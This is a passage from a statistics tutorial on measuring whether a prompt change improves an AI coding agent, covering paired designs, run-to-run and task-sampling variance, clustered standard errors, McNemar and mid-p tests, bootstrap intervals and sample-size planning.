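Suppose again that the paragraph turns six tasks that the agent never solved into tasks that it always solves, and does nothing else. Then δ is 1 for 3% of the tasks and 0 for the rest, so Var(δ) is 0.03 × 0.97, or 0.029. The 60 uncertain tasks contribute 0.075 in each condition, or 0.150 in total. The table shows how different designs affect each part:

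| Design | Task-sampling variance | Run-to-run variance | Standard error (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate sets of 200 tasks, one run each | 0.323 | 0.150 | 4.9 |
| Separate sets of 200 tasks, four runs each | 0.323 | 0.038 | 4.2 |
| The same 200 tasks, one run per condition | 0.029 | 0.150 | 3.0 |
| The same 200 tasks, four runs per condition | 0.029 | 0.038 | 1.8 |
| The same 800 tasks, one run per condition | 0.029 | 0.150 | 1.5 |

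Pairing reduces only the task-sampling part, and repeated runs reduce only the run-to-run part. More tasks reduce both, since the standard error is the square root of the total variance divided by the number of tasks. With K runs per task in each condition,

standard error² = [Var(δ) + (average of q(1 − q) + average of q′(1 − q′))/K] / N

If new tasks cost nothing to prepare, a fixed number of runs is therefore best spread over as many tasks as possible. Real tasks do cost something to prepare, because each needs a starting state and a reliable grader. In this example, a second run on each task becomes the better use of the budget once preparing a new task costs more than about 40% of running it once in both conditions.

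Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce run-to-run noise unless the agent will run at that temperature in use. In one of his examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its probabilities of being right are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so each probability becomes 0 or 1, and the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance of a single run was already 1/4 before the change, so lowering the temperature doesn't make the score more precise, and it removes the gain from repeating runs.

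### Calculations with several runs per task

Each task has K runs in each condition, and its success rate is a without the prompt and b with it. The difference for that task is d = b − a, and the net effect is the average of d over the N tasks. Its standard error is s/√N, where s is the standard deviation of the N differences. This standard error already covers both kinds of noise, because run-to-run noise in a and b also increases the spread of the differences.

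*When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) used this method with three runs per task, and several of its comparisons became significant only with pairing. It also reports that the standard deviation of cost across tasks was about ten times the standard error of the paired difference. Most of that factor comes from averaging over 93 or 100 tasks, which alone divides a standard deviation by almost ten. Without pairing, the standard error of the difference would be only about 1.4 times as large.

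Separating the two kinds of noise takes one more step. For each task, the run-to-run variance left in d is estimated by

a(1 − a)/(K − 1) + b(1 − b)/(K − 1)

If the agent solves a task in two of four runs without the prompt and three of four with it, this is 0.25/3 + 0.1875/3, or 0.146. Let r be the average over all tasks. The estimated task-sampling variance, Var(δ), is s² − r. It can be slightly negative by chance, in which case zero is a sensible estimate. With one run per condition, K − 1 is zero, so no estimate is possible.

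Without the subtraction, noise looks like variation in the prompt's effect. If the paragraph does nothing and the team runs each task four times per condition, s² will still be about 0.038, all of it noise from the runs. Adding tasks doesn't remove this bias. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, tested the correction on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, using five answers per model for each problem. Without the correction, the estimate had an error of about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled problems.

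Wang also simulated how much precision a team loses by estimating run-to-run noise from overall scores instead of results on individual questions. With five runs on 100 questions that a model answers correctly half the time, the estimate from overall scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from individual questions.

A common mistake is to treat 200 tasks with four runs per condition as 800 independent pairs. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) gives the correction. N tasks with K pairs each carry as much information as NK/(1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent pairs, where ρ is the share of Var(D) that lies between tasks. In the example with six repaired tasks, ρ is 0.029/0.179, or 16%, so the 800 pairs carry as much information as about 540 independent pairs.

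### What Wang measured

Miller recommended averaging over several answers but did not measure how much this helps on real comparisons. Wang measured this with an "all-pairs" method, which uses the question-level results of many models on a benchmark to make a paired comparison of every two models. The dataset covers more than 100,000 pairs. Plotting the standard error of each difference against accuracy shows how much noise is typical for that benchmark. The plots leave out pairs whose scores differ by more than five standard errors, because it is already clear which of those models is better.

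On most benchmarks, the total paired variance was close to

Var(A − B) ≈ E[A](1 − E[A])

where E[A] is the first model's average accuracy. The right-hand side is also the variance of a single model's score, so the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of one success rate. Without pairing, it would be √2 times as large.

Wang explains the rule with a simple model of question difficulty. Both models have the same probability u of answering a given question correctly, and they answer independently. They therefore disagree with probability 2u(1 − u), as two runs of the same model would. If p is the average accuracy and u follows a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, which puts most values of u near 0 or 1, the disagreement rate averages p(1 − p). Two models with equal accuracy match the rule when their outcomes correlate at exactly 0.5, the middle of the range Anthropic reports.

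For the invented example, the rule gives √(0.24/200), or 3.5 points, while the counts give 2.7 points. The rule probably overstates the noise for many prompt changes, because one agent's results under two prompts tend to match more closely than the results of two different models. The coding runs in *Continue or Restart?* had intraclass correlations of at least 0.71. If a prompt change barely affected such an agent, the standard error would be at least 24% below the rule's estimate. The rule is still useful for judging a published difference when only the success rates are available.

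Wang also found that run-to-run noise was usually larger than task-sampling noise in paired comparisons. On MATH500, the standard error from task sampling was typically less than half that from run-to-run noise. Which source is larger depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, most of the noise came from run-to-run variation at a temperature of 0.8 and from task sampling at 0.2, though the total noise was similar.

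The most extreme ratio comes from SWE-bench Verified, where Wang compared two models trained from the same checkpoint (a saved version of a model). The task-sampling standard error was about a sixth of the run-to-run standard error, so the task-sampling variance was about 1/36 of the run-to-run variance. With one prediction per task, the models differed by 1.7 standard errors. After averaging over five consecutive checkpoints, they differed by 3.5, which is roughly the increase this ratio implies.

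These were different stages of training, so the ratio may not hold for a prompt change. A prompt that adds a few tokens of general advice might have a similarly even effect across tasks, but one that supplies a missing command could make some tasks go from always failing to always passing and leave the rest unchanged. In the example with six such repairs, the task-sampling standard error is 44% of the run-to-run standard error, so repeated runs help less than they did for Wang.

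Zhou, Wen and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026). They ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems and found that unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval of the median model's score by only 14%. On average, a model got the same result in all five runs on 80% of the problems, so most of the variance came from differences in difficulty between problems.

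The two results are consistent because Zhou and colleagues analysed the scores of single models, whereas Wang analysed differences between scores. Subtracting one score from the other removes the effect of shared task difficulty, so the total variance is much smaller and most of it is run-to-run noise. A team that compares prompts on shared tasks can therefore gain far more from repeated runs than a team that wants a precise success rate.

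### Tasks that come in groups

The calculations so far treat tasks as independent draws, but coding tasks often come from the same few repositories. *SWE-ABS* (2026) lists only 12 source repositories for the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and 231 of the tasks come from the web framework Django. Adding a Django test command to the prompt could help on many of these tasks at once if the command is right, or harm them all if it is wrong.

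Clustered standard errors allow for this. The calculation subtracts the average D from each task's D and adds up the results within each repository. It then squares each repository's total, sums the squares, takes the square root of that sum, and divides the root by N. Miller gives this formula for paired differences.

Suppose the 200 tasks come from 20 repositories with ten tasks each, and the prompt makes 6 repairs and no regressions. The ordinary standard error is 1.2 points wherever the repairs fall. If all six are in one repository, the deviations from the mean change sum to 6 − 10 × 0.03 = 5.7 in that repository and −0.3 in each of the other 19. The clustered standard error is then √(5.7² + 19 × 0.3²)/200, or 2.9 points. If the six repairs are in six different repositories, the clustered standard error is 1.0 points. The three-point gain is good evidence of a general benefit in the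 second case, but in the first it may reflect something specific to one project.

The correlation ρ between the differences of two tasks in the same group gives a quick estimate of how much clustering increases the variance. With m tasks per group, clustering multiplies the variance by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that even modest correlations matter. With groups of ten and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The 200 tasks then carry as much information as 105 independent ones, and the standard error for 18 repairs and 12 regressions rises from 2.7 to 3.8 points.

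Unequal group sizes make this worse. In that case, m is the sum of the squared group sizes divided by the number of tasks. For SWE-bench Verified it is 129, while the average group size is 42. A within-group correlation of 0.01 would make its 500 tasks equivalent to about 220 independent tasks.

Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors on three benchmarks. The clustered error was 3.05 times as large on DROP, where many questions share a passage of text, and 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which has the same maths problems in several languages. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10. These ratios are for single scores. The ratio for a difference must be calculated from the differences, because it could be smaller if subtraction removes shared difficulty, or larger if the new prompt suits some groups of questions much better than others.

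With few repositories, even a clustered standard error is unreliable. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) reanalysed its comparisons with repositories as the unit. On tasks from 11 repositories in SWE-bench Verified, the treatment raised the share of solved tasks by 17.2 percentage points, with an interval from 9.6 to 20.1. Only six repositories showed any difference, all of them gains. A test that counted only the direction of each difference narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.0625). On SWE-bench Pro, where all 11 repositories improved, the same test gave p = 0.006.

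Clustering by repository makes sense if the team wants to use the prompt on new repositories. If its agent will only ever work on the 20 repositories in the test, differences between them are part of the prompt's real effect rather than sampling noise. Wang's measurements don't account for clustering, so they may understate task-sampling noise for benchmarks with strongly related tasks.

### Why a shared random seed pairs little

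A random seed fixes the sequence of random numbers that a sampler uses to pick tokens. Giving both conditions the same seed might make their outcomes on a given task correlate more strongly, and the run-to-run noise would then partly cancel when the two are compared.

Sharing random numbers can work for short answers. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gave different models the same prompts and the same random numbers. On multiple-choice questions with single-letter answers, comparing two small Llama models took 40% fewer samples for the same precision, and the reduction reached 75% for very similar models. For very different models, the correlation was essentially zero, so the shared randomness made no difference.

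A new prompt changes the next-token probabilities from the start. Once the runs with the old and new prompts pick different tokens, they continue from different texts, and the same random number no longer leads to the same choice. An agent's run contains thousands of tokens, along with tool results that depend on its earlier actions, so little of the initial match is likely to remain.

In *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) made 18 comparisons between versions of customer-service agents that differed in their written rules or trained weights, using the same seeds on both sides. Across all tasks, the paired outcomes correlated at 0.34 to 0.55. Within a task, the correlation was between −0.09 and 0.07, so matching the seeds had practically no effect. The simulated customer's first message differed in 59% of the same-seed pairs, even though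 the simulator ran at temperature zero and the greeting was fixed. Outcomes were no more closely related when the first messages matched.

Using one seed for every task can also make the tasks' outcomes correlated, whereas the standard-error formulas above assume independent runs. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) tested models repeatedly on the same questions. Outcomes were correlated when all the questions in a run shared a seed, because a random number that favoured the answer "B" on one question could favour it on others too. Ali detected no such pattern in 12 experiments where each answer had its own seed. Each task therefore needs its own seed, and each repeat needs a new one.

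### These tasks or new ones

"Did the prompt help on these 200 tasks?" and "Would it help on new tasks like them?" have different error bars. For the tasks in the test, only run-to-run noise matters, and the standard error is √(r/N), with r as defined above. For new tasks, the standard error is s/√N, which also includes task-sampling noise. With the paragraph that repairs six impossible tasks, the two develop as follows:

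| Runs per task in each condition | Standard error for these tasks (points) | Standard error for new tasks (points) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 16 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.2 |

With enough runs, the team would know for certain that the prompt gained three points on the team's 200 tasks. For new tasks, the 95% confidence interval would still run from about 0.6 to 5.4 points, because another 200 tasks might include two or ten of the kind the paragraph repairs.

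Treating every run as an independent observation gives the wrong interval for a model's score, both on new problems and on the same problems. When Zhou and colleagues pooled their 495 runs per model this way, the interval was typically half as wide as it should have been for new problems and twice as wide as it should have been for the same 99 problems.

The narrower error bar is right when a team cares only about the tasks it tested, such as a fixed set of jobs that an agent repeats every night. Wang's example is a driving theory test whose questions are all published. Most teams want to know how a prompt will do on future tasks, so they need the wider error bar.

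A very small set of tasks is enough to answer only the narrower question with any confidence. Jarmak describes a comparison on five tasks in which one configuration led by 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, mostly because of a lead of 0.300 on a single task. After three runs per configuration, the lead on that task was zero and the overall difference was 0.0035. Jarmak limits the conclusion to those five tasks, which is reasonable because five differences give very little information about how much an effect varies across a wider range of tasks.

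Even the wider error bar assumes that the test tasks are a random sample of the work the agent will face. Benchmarks are rarely built that way. Zhou and colleagues took the most recent public problems from one website, and call the idea of a larger population behind them an idealisation. A team could come closer by drawing tasks at random from its own recent requests. But if next month's requests come from a new customer or involve another programming language, the prompt's average effect may change, and a standard error calculated from the old tasks doesn't account for that.

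## Testing a difference and planning the sample size

The standard error shows how far chance could have moved a net effect. A team still has to decide whether chance alone could plausibly explain the effect it measured. Before the run, it also has to work out how many tasks it needs to answer that question. Both answers depend heavily on the number of changed pairs.

### McNemar's exact test

If a prompt change has no effect, each changed pair is equally likely to be a repair or a regression, like the toss of a fair coin. McNemar's exact test takes the number of changed pairs as given. Its p-value is the probability that this many fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as the repairs and regressions did.

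The invented example has 18 repairs and 12 regressions, so its p-value is the 36% given earlier. Thirty fair coin tosses produce 12 or fewer tails 18% of the time and 12 or fewer heads another 18% of the time, which adds up to 36%.

If the 200 tasks had shown 8 repairs and 1 regression, the comparison would be with nine coin tosses, which have 2⁹ = 512 equally likely sequences. Ten of these have at most one tail and another ten have at most one head, so the p-value is 20/512, or 0.039. The net gain of seven tasks is only one more than in the invented example, but it is significant because only one task regressed.

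Five changed pairs can never reach significance, so six is the minimum, and all six must go the same way. With more changed pairs, some can go against the trend, but the net effect has to be larger:

| Changed pairs | Least uneven split with p < 0.05 | Net effect on 200 tasks (points) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 | 6 to 0 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 9 to 1 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 15 to 5 | 5.0 |
| 30 | 21 to 9 | 6.0 |
| 86 | 53 to 33 | 10.0 |

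With 30 changed pairs, the prompt in the invented example would have needed twice the gain it showed to reach statistical significance. Unchanged pairs don't affect the p-value. Eight repairs and one regression give a p-value of 0.039 on both 20 tasks and 2,000 tasks, but the net gain is 35 percentage points on 20 tasks and 0.35 points on 2,000, so the net effect should be reported with the p-value.

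The test also detects only a net improvement or decline. In simulations, *Instability Floors* (2026) found that it had almost no power to detect an effect that raises some cases and lowers others by the same amount. A prompt change that breaks as many tasks as it repairs will therefore look harmless, even if it changes far more outcomes than rerunning the same prompt would.

### The mid-p version

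The exact test is stricter than its 5% threshold suggests. With nine changed pairs, a split of 8 to 1 gives a p-value of 0.039 and a split of 7 to 2 gives 0.18, and no split gives a value between them. A prompt change with no net effect therefore produces a false alarm 3.9% of the time when nine pairs change, and never when five or fewer do.

The mid-p version counts half the probability of the observed split and the full probability of more uneven ones. This lowers the p-value for 8 against 1 from 0.039 to 0.021, and for 18 against 12 from 0.36 to 0.28. Five repairs and no regressions now give 0.031. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) argues for mid-p as a balance between exact tests, which are too cautious, and approximate ones, which often exceed their stated error rate.

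Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared the exact and mid-p versions of the test on simulated sets of 500 pairs, with effects chosen to give 80% power. The exact version typically detected the effect 76% of the time, and the mid-p version 79%. Both had false alarm rates within about one percentage point of 5%.

The choice between the exact test and mid-p matters mainly when the p-value is near the threshold. On the 10,042 questions of the benchmark HellaSwag, the model gemma-7B was right on 295 that Llama-3-8B got wrong, and wrong on 249 that Llama-3-8B got right. The exact test gives p = 0.054 and mid-p gives 0.049. A team should choose the version before seeing either number, so that it can't pick the verdict it prefers. Mid-p is a sensible default. The exact test is better if there are only a handful of changed pairs and a false alarm would be serious,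 because mid-p doesn't guarantee that the false-alarm rate stays within the threshold. With exactly five changed pairs and a 5% threshold, mid-p's false-alarm rate is 6.25%.

### Several runs per task

With several runs per condition, each task has a success rate in each condition instead of a single outcome, so McNemar's test does not apply directly. A sign-flip test works on the difference between the two rates. If the prompt has no effect on a task, the labels "with" and "without" are interchangeable, so a difference of +0.5 is as likely as −0.5. The test flips the signs of the tasks' differences in every possible combination, or in a large random sample of combinations, and counts how often the total is at least as far from zero as the observed total.

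Suppose each task has four runs per condition, and only eight tasks have different success rates with and without the prompt. Two gain 0.75, three gain 0.5, two gain 0.25 and one loses 0.25, for a total of +3.25. Of the 256 possible sign combinations, four give a total of 3.25 or more and four give −3.25 or less, so the sign-flip test's p-value is 8/256, or 0.03. A test that counts only the directions, seven gains and one loss, would give 0.07 because it gives a gain of 0.75 the same weight as a loss of 0.25. With one run per task in each condition, the sign-flip test is identical to McNemar's exact test.

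A paired bootstrap produces a confidence interval instead. It draws 200 tasks at random from the 200 in the test, allowing repeats, and averages their differences. After several thousand draws, the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. The method also works for graders that give partial credit, and Kotawala recommends it for them. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides both methods in a Python library that takes a table of results per task.

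The bootstrap has to resample whole tasks, keeping all the runs of each task together. *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (2026) compares prompts for generating analytics code on 304 queries, and resamples whole queries because resampling individual rows would understate the uncertainty.

The same mistake can produce a false positive in McNemar's test. For example, a prompt might turn one task from never solved to always solved, while every other task has the same outcome in every run, with either prompt. With six runs per condition, counting every run as a separate pair gives six repairs, no regressions and p = 0.03. This is good evidence that the prompt helps on that one task, but very little evidence about other tasks. The sign-flip test on task averages has only one non-zero difference, so its p-value is 1.

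Pooling the runs is valid for testing a narrower hypothesis, that the prompt change has no effect on any of the tested tasks. Under that hypothesis, if the runs are independent, each changed pair is equally likely to be a repair or a regression, including pairs from repeated runs of the same task. But most teams want to know about tasks they haven't tested.

The error can also occur at the planning stage. The power calculation for *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* treated pairs as independent and converted the required number of pairs into repeats of 36 tasks. With 13 repeats per task, the design effect ranged from 2.4 to 12.4. At the upper end, 13 repeats provided barely more information than one. The paper notes that its power depends on the number of tasks, 36, which was not based on a calculation.

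*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) corrects a similar plan before any runs. Its main experiment has 288 starting states from 144 tasks, with three runs of each state per condition. The 864 runs per condition are equivalent to only about 400 to 550 independent runs, so the design can reliably detect differences of 8 to 10 points, rather than the 4 to 5 points stated in an earlier draft.

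### Small task sets

The usual interval of two standard errors on each side relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. With few tasks, the approximation can be poor. If an agent has the same outcome with and without a prompt on each of 20 tasks, the standard error of the difference is zero, and the interval contains only zero. But even if the prompt changed the outcome on 14% of such tasks, a sample of 20 would show no change about 5% of the time.

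Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals miss the true value. They simulated test results with known true values, using 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. For a single model, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. When two models answered the same small set of questions, both the standard paired interval and the bootstrap interval were much too narrow.

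Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals, which combine the data with a prior, a range of values considered plausible in advance. In their simulation, these intervals had close to the right coverage at every sample size. However, the simulation drew its true values from the same kind of distribution that the Bayesian method assumed, which favours that method. When they used mismatched priors, coverage was still generally at least as good as with the standard interval.

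Their default assumptions suit two different models better than two prompts for one agent. The defaults are that any pair of accuracies between 0% and 100% is possible and that the models probably agree only moderately. Two versions of one agent usually agree on most tasks, so the interval from a small set of tasks will probably be wider than necessary.

A simpler option is an exact interval for the share of changed pairs that are repairs. For 18 repairs out of 30 changed pairs, the interval runs from 41% to 77%, and for 8 out of 9, it runs from 52% to almost 100%. A share of 50% means no net effect, so only the second result clearly favours the prompt. The interval is valid even with very few changed pairs, but it describes the balance between repairs and regressions rather than the size of the gain.

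### A prompt tested without pairs

*PARLEY*, the study of agents that solve puzzles together, shows the drawback of an unpaired test. The study added instructions to address six common kinds of failure. One instruction was never to resubmit an answer that had already failed. The success rate rose from 60.5% in 400 baseline conversations to 70.5% in 200 conversations with the instructions. Fisher's exact test, which is unpaired, gave p = 0.019.

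All four kinds of puzzle improved, by 7 to 13 points, but none of the improvements was statistically significant (p-values from 0.16 to 0.42). This is unsurprising with 100 baseline conversations and 50 others per puzzle type. For the map puzzle, the standard error of the difference was about 8 points, so an effect would have needed to be around 23 points to have an 80% chance of being detected.

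The overall test pooled all the conversations across puzzle types. Baseline success ranged from 34% to 80% across types, and pooling counts this variation as noise. Comparing within each type and averaging the four differences lowers the standard error from 4.0 to 3.8 points and the p-value to about 0.008. The 95% interval for the ten-point gain is then 2.6 to 17.4 points.

Each conversation began with a randomly generated or selected puzzle, so the study could have made proper pairs by using each puzzle once with the instructions and once without. If the two outcomes on the same puzzle had a correlation of about 0.27 within a type, 200 such pairs would have matched the precision of the within-type comparison with 400 conversations instead of 600. The actual correlation is unknown because the study did not deliberately repeat any puzzle.

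Pairing would not have made up for having only four puzzle types. Gains on all four give p = 0.125 by the coin-toss argument, so the evidence that a fifth type would benefit is weak.

### How many tasks

Let δ be the true net effect, as a fraction of all tasks. With one run per condition, the standard error from the previous section is √((share of changed pairs − δ²)/N).

A measured effect is significant at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The measured effect varies around the true one, and 80% of the time it is no more than 0.84 standard errors below it. To clear the threshold 80% of the time, the true effect must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors from zero. Setting δ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for N gives

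N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (share of changed pairs − δ²) / δ²

| Share of changed pairs | 10 points | 5 points | 3 points | 2 points |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | – | 150 | 430 | 970 |
| 10% | 70 | 310 | 860 | 2,000 |
| 15% | 110 | 460 | 1,300 | 2,900 |
| 20% | 150 | 620 | 1,700 | 3,900 |
| 30% | 230 | 930 | 2,600 | 5,900 |

One cell is empty because a prompt that changes 5% of outcomes cannot produce a net gain of 10 percentage points. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of tasks needed, and halving the share of changed pairs roughly halves that number.

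In the invented example, 15% of the pairs changed, so detecting a true gain of three points would take about 1,300 tasks, but the team had only 200. For a fixed number of tasks, N, the formula gives the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true effect that the test would detect 80% of the time. It is approximately 2.8 × √(share of changed pairs/N), or about 7.5 points for the team's test. For the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with one run per condition and 15% to 20% of pairs changed, it is about 5 points.

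The minimum detectable effect varies between comparisons on the same benchmark. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) tests changes to systems that answer questions about videos. It treats a 3.0-point gain from one kind of change as more informative than a 3.5-point gain from another on the same number of questions, because the first kind altered only 2.5% to 7.5% of the outcomes.

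The minimum detectable effect is larger than the smallest measured effect that can be significant. With 60 tasks, the smallest significant result is six changes, all in the same direction. Sethi calls this 10-point difference the minimum detectable effect. But if a method truly repairs 10% of tasks and breaks none, there will be at least six repairs in 60 tasks only 56% of the time. For an 80% chance of at least six repairs, the true effect has to be about 13 points.

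Sethi also calculates that detecting a five-point effect with no regressions requires 157 tasks. The formula gives 149, which is close given that the test would use only about eight changed pairs. Kotawala checked the formula by repeatedly drawing random samples from real results for three pairs of models. McNemar's test was significant in 80% to 83% of samples of the recommended size, and in about 70% of samples with a fifth fewer questions.

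### Estimating the share of changed pairs

Choosing a sample size before the test requires an estimate of the share of pairs whose outcome will change. A control that compares two runs of the same configuration gives a good starting estimate, and the repairs and regressions caused by the new prompt usually add to it.

If the estimated share of changed pairs turns out to be wrong, the sample size can be revised partway through. *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test* (2026) describes this for medical trials, where the number of patients is recalculated from the share of changed pairs observed so far, while the effect to be detected stays the same. A team testing a prompt could do the same after its first 200 tasks, using a script that reports how many pairs changed but hides which way. This does not increase the risk of a false alarm, because the team hasn't seen the direction of the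 changes and, if the prompt has no net effect, each change is still equally likely to be a repair or a regression. The risk does increase if the team looks at the net effect and keeps adding tasks until it becomes significant.

It can be simpler to plan the number of changed pairs. According to *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing models' fairness, detecting a true 75-to-25 split takes about 30 changed pairs. Detecting the 60-to-40 split in the invented example would take about 190, which is again about 1,300 tasks if 15% of pairs change.

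These numbers all assume independent tasks. If tasks come in groups, such as several from one repository, the required number must be multiplied by the design effect. Kotawala's extreme case is a gap of 6.6 points between two neighbours on a leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. If the questions were independent, 433 would be enough. But the gap came mostly from certain subjects, and allowing for this raised the requirement to about 13,600. Adding questions in the same 14 subjects would hardly help, because the variation between subjects would remain.

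Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested whether earlier results can predict how much precision is lost when tasks are grouped by repository. On SWE-bench Verified, 40 tasks from two repositories gave a score about as precise as 26 tasks picked at random. Public results from ten other agents predicted the increase in the standard deviation to within 3% for a typical agent. Qiu studied single scores, so a team planning a paired test would need to do the same calculation for differences, ideally using its own earlier prompt tests.

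### What pairing saves, and a calculator error

Kotawala applied the paired formula and an unpaired one to 40 comparisons between five small models. Pairing reduced the required number of questions by a median factor of 2.15 (range 1.33 to 5.39). The factor is close to 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two models' outcomes. Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, although Miller recommends analysing paired differences.

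In the invented example, the correlation between the two conditions is 0.68, and pairing reduces the number of tasks needed per condition by a factor of about 3.2. Detecting a three-point difference would take 1,300 shared tasks, compared with about 4,100 in each of two separate sets.

Many sample-size calculators handle only the unpaired case, and adapting their output to paired data is risky. In Kotawala's example, accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation ρ of 0.3 require 1,028 shared questions. Kotawala reports that a standard textbook formula and two common tools, G\*Power and the R package pwr, give 736 per group. Multiplying this by 1 − ρ to account for the pairing gives 515, about half the number needed.

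The shortcut fails because 736 accounts for the variance of only one of the two scores. Comparing two separate groups at these accuracies takes about 1,470 questions in each, and multiplying that by 0.7 gives the correct figure of 1,030. A team can check its own tool against this example, but skipping the conversion and putting the share of changed pairs into the formula is safer.

### How many repeated runs

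A team with a fixed set of tasks can add runs instead. Let σ be the standard deviation of the total score from one run of the whole set to the next. The average of n runs has variance σ²/n, and the difference between two such averages has variance 2σ²/n. Setting δ equal to 2.8 standard errors again gives the number of runs per condition:

n = 2 × 2.8² × σ²/δ²

Bjarnason and colleagues derive the same formula. With their median σ of 1.5 points, it takes 9 runs per condition to detect a two-point improvement and 36 to detect a one-point improvement. Across the agents they measured, σ ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, so detecting a one-point improvement could take from 8 to 51 runs per condition.

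In the invented example, the 60 uncertain tasks each have a variance of 0.25. The number of tasks solved in a run therefore has a variance of 15 and a standard deviation of 3.87, or 1.94 percentage points on 200 tasks. Detecting a difference of three percentage points requires 2 × 2.8² × 1.94²/3² = 6.6 runs per condition, which rounds up to 7.

The formula treats σ as known. Bjarnason and colleagues' table lists one or two runs as enough for a five-point improvement, which is true only if earlier runs have established σ. Two runs per condition give almost no information about σ. Jarmak cites a recommendation of at least 20 pilot runs for estimating this kind of variance. Fewer are enough if the team calculates σ from the results on individual tasks, as in the example, rather than from total scores.

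### More tasks or more runs

For the invented prompt, the two approaches take about the same number of runs. Running 1,300 tasks once per condition takes 2,600 runs, and running 200 tasks seven times per condition takes 2,800. The second approach saves the team from preparing 1,100 more tasks, but the team can conclude only that the prompt helps on those 200.

For a conclusion about new tasks, task-sampling noise counts too. With the variances from the earlier example, in which the paragraph repairs six impossible tasks, detecting a three-point gain on new tasks takes:

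| Runs per task in each condition | Tasks | Total runs | Total cost if preparing a task costs as much as ten runs |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1,560 | 3,100 | 18,700 |
| 2 | 910 | 3,600 | 12,700 |
| 4 | 580 | 4,600 | 10,500 |
| 8 | 420 | 6,700 | 10,800 |
| Unlimited | 250 | – | – |

If preparing a task costs as much as ten runs, it is best to run each task four or five times per condition. An 80% chance of establishing a three-point gain on new tasks requires at least about 250 tasks, however many times each is run, so 200 tasks would not be enough.

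Repeats can sometimes make much smaller effects detectable. Jarmak cites an example from Miller in which sampling more answers per question lowered the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Repeats also make it possible to estimate run-to-run noise. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests whether agents discriminate between people, reaches 97% power for a medium-sized effect with either 50 sets of matched cases run twice or 36 sets run three times. It recommends the second design because the third run gives a better estimate of that noise and the design requires only 8% more runs in total.

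### Power calculated from the observed effect

After a non-significant result, a power calculation based on the measured effect can't show that the gain was real, because it assumes that it was. The invented test would detect a true gain of three points about 20% of the time. Someone who likes the prompt could mistakenly use that figure to argue that the gain was real and the test too small to show it.

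This argument is circular because it assumes that the measured three points are the true effect, which is the thing in doubt. The data are compatible with anything from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 8.4. Power at the observed effect adds no information, since the p-value determines it. A result with p = 0.05 always has an observed power of about 50%, and a higher p-value means lower observed power.

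Kotawala's main measure, the "resolution ratio", comes close to this problem. It divides the actual number of questions by the number needed if the observed gap were the true one. The ratio is about one half for the two models on HellaSwag. Kotawala presents it as a description of the benchmark's size rather than as evidence about which model is better, and notes that for a single comparison it adds no information beyond the p-value.

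The effect size in a power calculation should be the smallest gain that would justify adopting the new prompt. If the new paragraph would be worth its extra tokens only with a gain of at least three points, the team should plan for three points, whatever a pilot showed. If the team would adopt the prompt for a one-point gain, it needs more than 1,300 tasks, because a test on 1,300 tasks would detect such a gain only about 15% of the time.

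### Why small significant results exaggerate

A small test can reach significance only with a large measured effect. In the invented test, with about 15% changed pairs, the measured effect has to be at least 5.4 points by the normal approximation. If the true gain is three points, every significant gain overstates it by at least 80%. For 200 tasks and 15% changed pairs, the same approximation gives:

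| True gain (points) | Chance of a significant result | Average size of significant results (points) | Share of significant results with the wrong sign |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 7% | 6.5 | 15% |
| 3 | 20% | 6.9 | 1% |
| 5 | 45% | 7.4 | 0% |
| 7.5 | 80% | 8.5 | 0% |

A significant result here would typically show a gain of about seven points whether the true gain is one point or five, so its size is almost useless for telling the two apart.

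Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) shows the same pattern in comparisons of language systems, where the exaggeration grows with smaller test sets, smaller true differences and less agreement between the systems. According to *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020), significant results from medical trials with 13% power overstate the effect by a factor of about 2.9 on average. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) shows that whenever power is below 50%, confidence intervals for significant results alone contain the true value less often than their stated confidence level.

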